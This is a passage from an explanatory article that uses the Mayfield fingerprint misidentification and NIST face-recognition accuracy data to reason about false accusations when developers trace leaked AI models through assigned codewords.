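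The search computer returned lists of up to 20 candidates, ranked by similarity. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case*, Mayfield was fourth on one of them. The FBI examiner decided that Mayfield's print matched and, following normal practice, did not compare the remaining candidates on that list. A second examiner confirmed the match, and a unit chief agreed. The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May. On 19 May a court-appointed expert also attributed the print to him, and that day the Spanish police announced that it belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. Mayfield left jail the next day.

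Four experienced people had made the same mistake, mainly because Mayfield's fingerprint really did resemble the Madrid print. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* found that examiners had used ten features of the Madrid print to identify Mayfield, and that other examiners later used the same ten to identify Daoud. The investigators called this extremely unusual. They also stressed that a search of so many prints is designed to find "the closest possible non-matches" if it doesn't find the source.

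Nobody knew p, the chance that an innocent person's print would match. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General found no systematic study of how often two people's prints agree so well. If p were one in 47 million, a search of 47 million people would still find one innocent person on average, so Np would be 1. With a 50% prior and an 80% detection rate, a lone match would then mean guilt only 40% of the time. There was also reason to doubt the prior, because the print came from a bag in Spain and the FBI had no evidence that Mayfield had recently been abroad. The Inspector General's office noted that the FBI's investigation never found anything that specifically tied him to the attack.

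Ken Smith, a fingerprint examiner, told the investigators that he had encountered 25 to 30 wrong identifications in 14 years on a certification board. All but one involved a candidate from a computer search. This fits the idea that searches find misleading likenesses, though the count would be more informative if Smith had also known what share of all identifications came from searches.

The way the examiners read the Madrid print also contributed to the error. The FBI examiner had marked 15 features that it supposedly shared with Mayfield's print, but five of them were not on Daoud's finger. These five were blurred or ambiguous places in the Madrid print, and the investigators concluded that the examiners had read them with Mayfield's print in mind. None of the five was among the features that the examiner had entered for the search.

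A developer can make this mistake with a damaged codeword. Suppose 5 of 48 positions are unreadable, and the developer notices that Cedar is the closest match and fills in the gaps to agree with Cedar's codeword. At a threshold of 44 matching positions, this raises an innocent recipient's false-match rate about twentyfold, from 0.8 to 16 in a billion. The developer can avoid this by finishing the reading of the suspect model, including deciding how to treat unreadable positions, before looking at anyone's codeword.

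### Face searches in databases of millions

Face recognition has much better measurements. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tests it with databases of millions of photographs. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a June presentation of NIST's work, describes a database of 12 million faces in which current algorithms can find a person from a photograph in shadow or at a steep angle. Grother concludes that a face search succeeds every time if several conditions are met, including that the person is in the database (g = 100%).

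Headline accuracy figures often depend on an unstated assumption that the source is on the list. In 2019 NIST reported that, with good portraits, the best face recognition algorithms failed to rank the right person first in only about 0.1% of searches among 12 million people. That is the error rate of a nearest-match rule when the source is certain to be on the list. For at least 5% of images, the right person often came first but with a score too weak to distinguish from a false match. If the person might be missing from the database, those images are useless without a human check. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reported 99.88% correct matches in the 12-million-face test in 2023, but that figure can't be turned into a probability of guilt without a false-positive rate.

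More useful figures report the miss rate at a given false-positive rate for a whole search. That false-positive rate already accounts for the size of the database, so it replaces Np. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that, in NIST's July 2024 results, an NEC algorithm missed 0.15% of people who were in the database and gave false positives in 0.1% of searches for people who were not. At these rates, the probability that a match is right still depends heavily on the prior. It is 99.9% if half of all searches are for someone in the database, 91% if one in 100 is, and 50% if one in 1,000 is.

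A fixed limit on false positives per search also becomes harder to meet as the database grows. NIST's mugshot rankings allow false positives in 0.3% of searches, according to slides by the face-recognition company ROC. If the false matches are spread evenly across comparisons, that limit allows one in 4 billion comparisons with a database of 12 million faces, and one in 5.3 billion with 16 million.

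But false matches are more likely between some people than others. Grother attributes high scores between supposedly different people in the 12-million-face test to twins, siblings and records that list one person under two identities. People from some parts of the world are also more likely to be confused with each other. When one algorithm compared photographs two at a time at a single threshold, its false-match rate among men aged 20 to 35 ranged from about one in 24,000 to one in 1,550, depending on where the men were born.

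### What is different about assigned codewords

A developer who draws codewords at random avoids most of these problems. Cedar's codeword has no related codewords that resemble it, and no group of recipients is more likely to be confused than another. Two codewords can be alike by chance, but the developer can compare them all and redraw the closest pairs before anyone receives a copy. Most importantly, the developer can calculate p, and so doesn't need the kind of rarity study that was missing in Mayfield's case. The high error rates of large fingerprint and face searches therefore don't imply similar rates for large lists of recipients.

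This advantage disappears if the suspect model's answers depend on the codewords. *BlackCATT* reports that after some merged models were pruned and retrained, false accusations fell on specific recipients. The calculated p is then too low, the calculated probability of guilt is too high, and a longer codeword may not help.

Detecting model fingerprints is less reliable than recognizing faces. The best face systems miss a fraction of 1% of the people they look for, but Grother's conditions for a successful search include an image of reasonable quality that nobody has manipulated. Someone leaking a model can fine-tune, prune or merge it to remove the fingerprint, and a check for a damaged fingerprint may miss nearly every leaker. The developer can measure d for the kinds of damage it thinks of, but it can't be sure that the leaker used one of them.

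Record-keeping mistakes are possible with both DNA evidence and model fingerprints. Balding and Donnelly set laboratory error aside in their analysis but noted that it must be dealt with in practice. The equivalent for a developer is sending Birch the copy labelled as Cedar's. If that happens to one copy in 1,000, the fingerprint alone can't raise the probability of guilt above about 99.9%, however long the matching codeword is. A likelihood ratio in the billions accounts only for the risk of coincidence, and when the ratio is that high, a false match is more likely to come from a clerical error.
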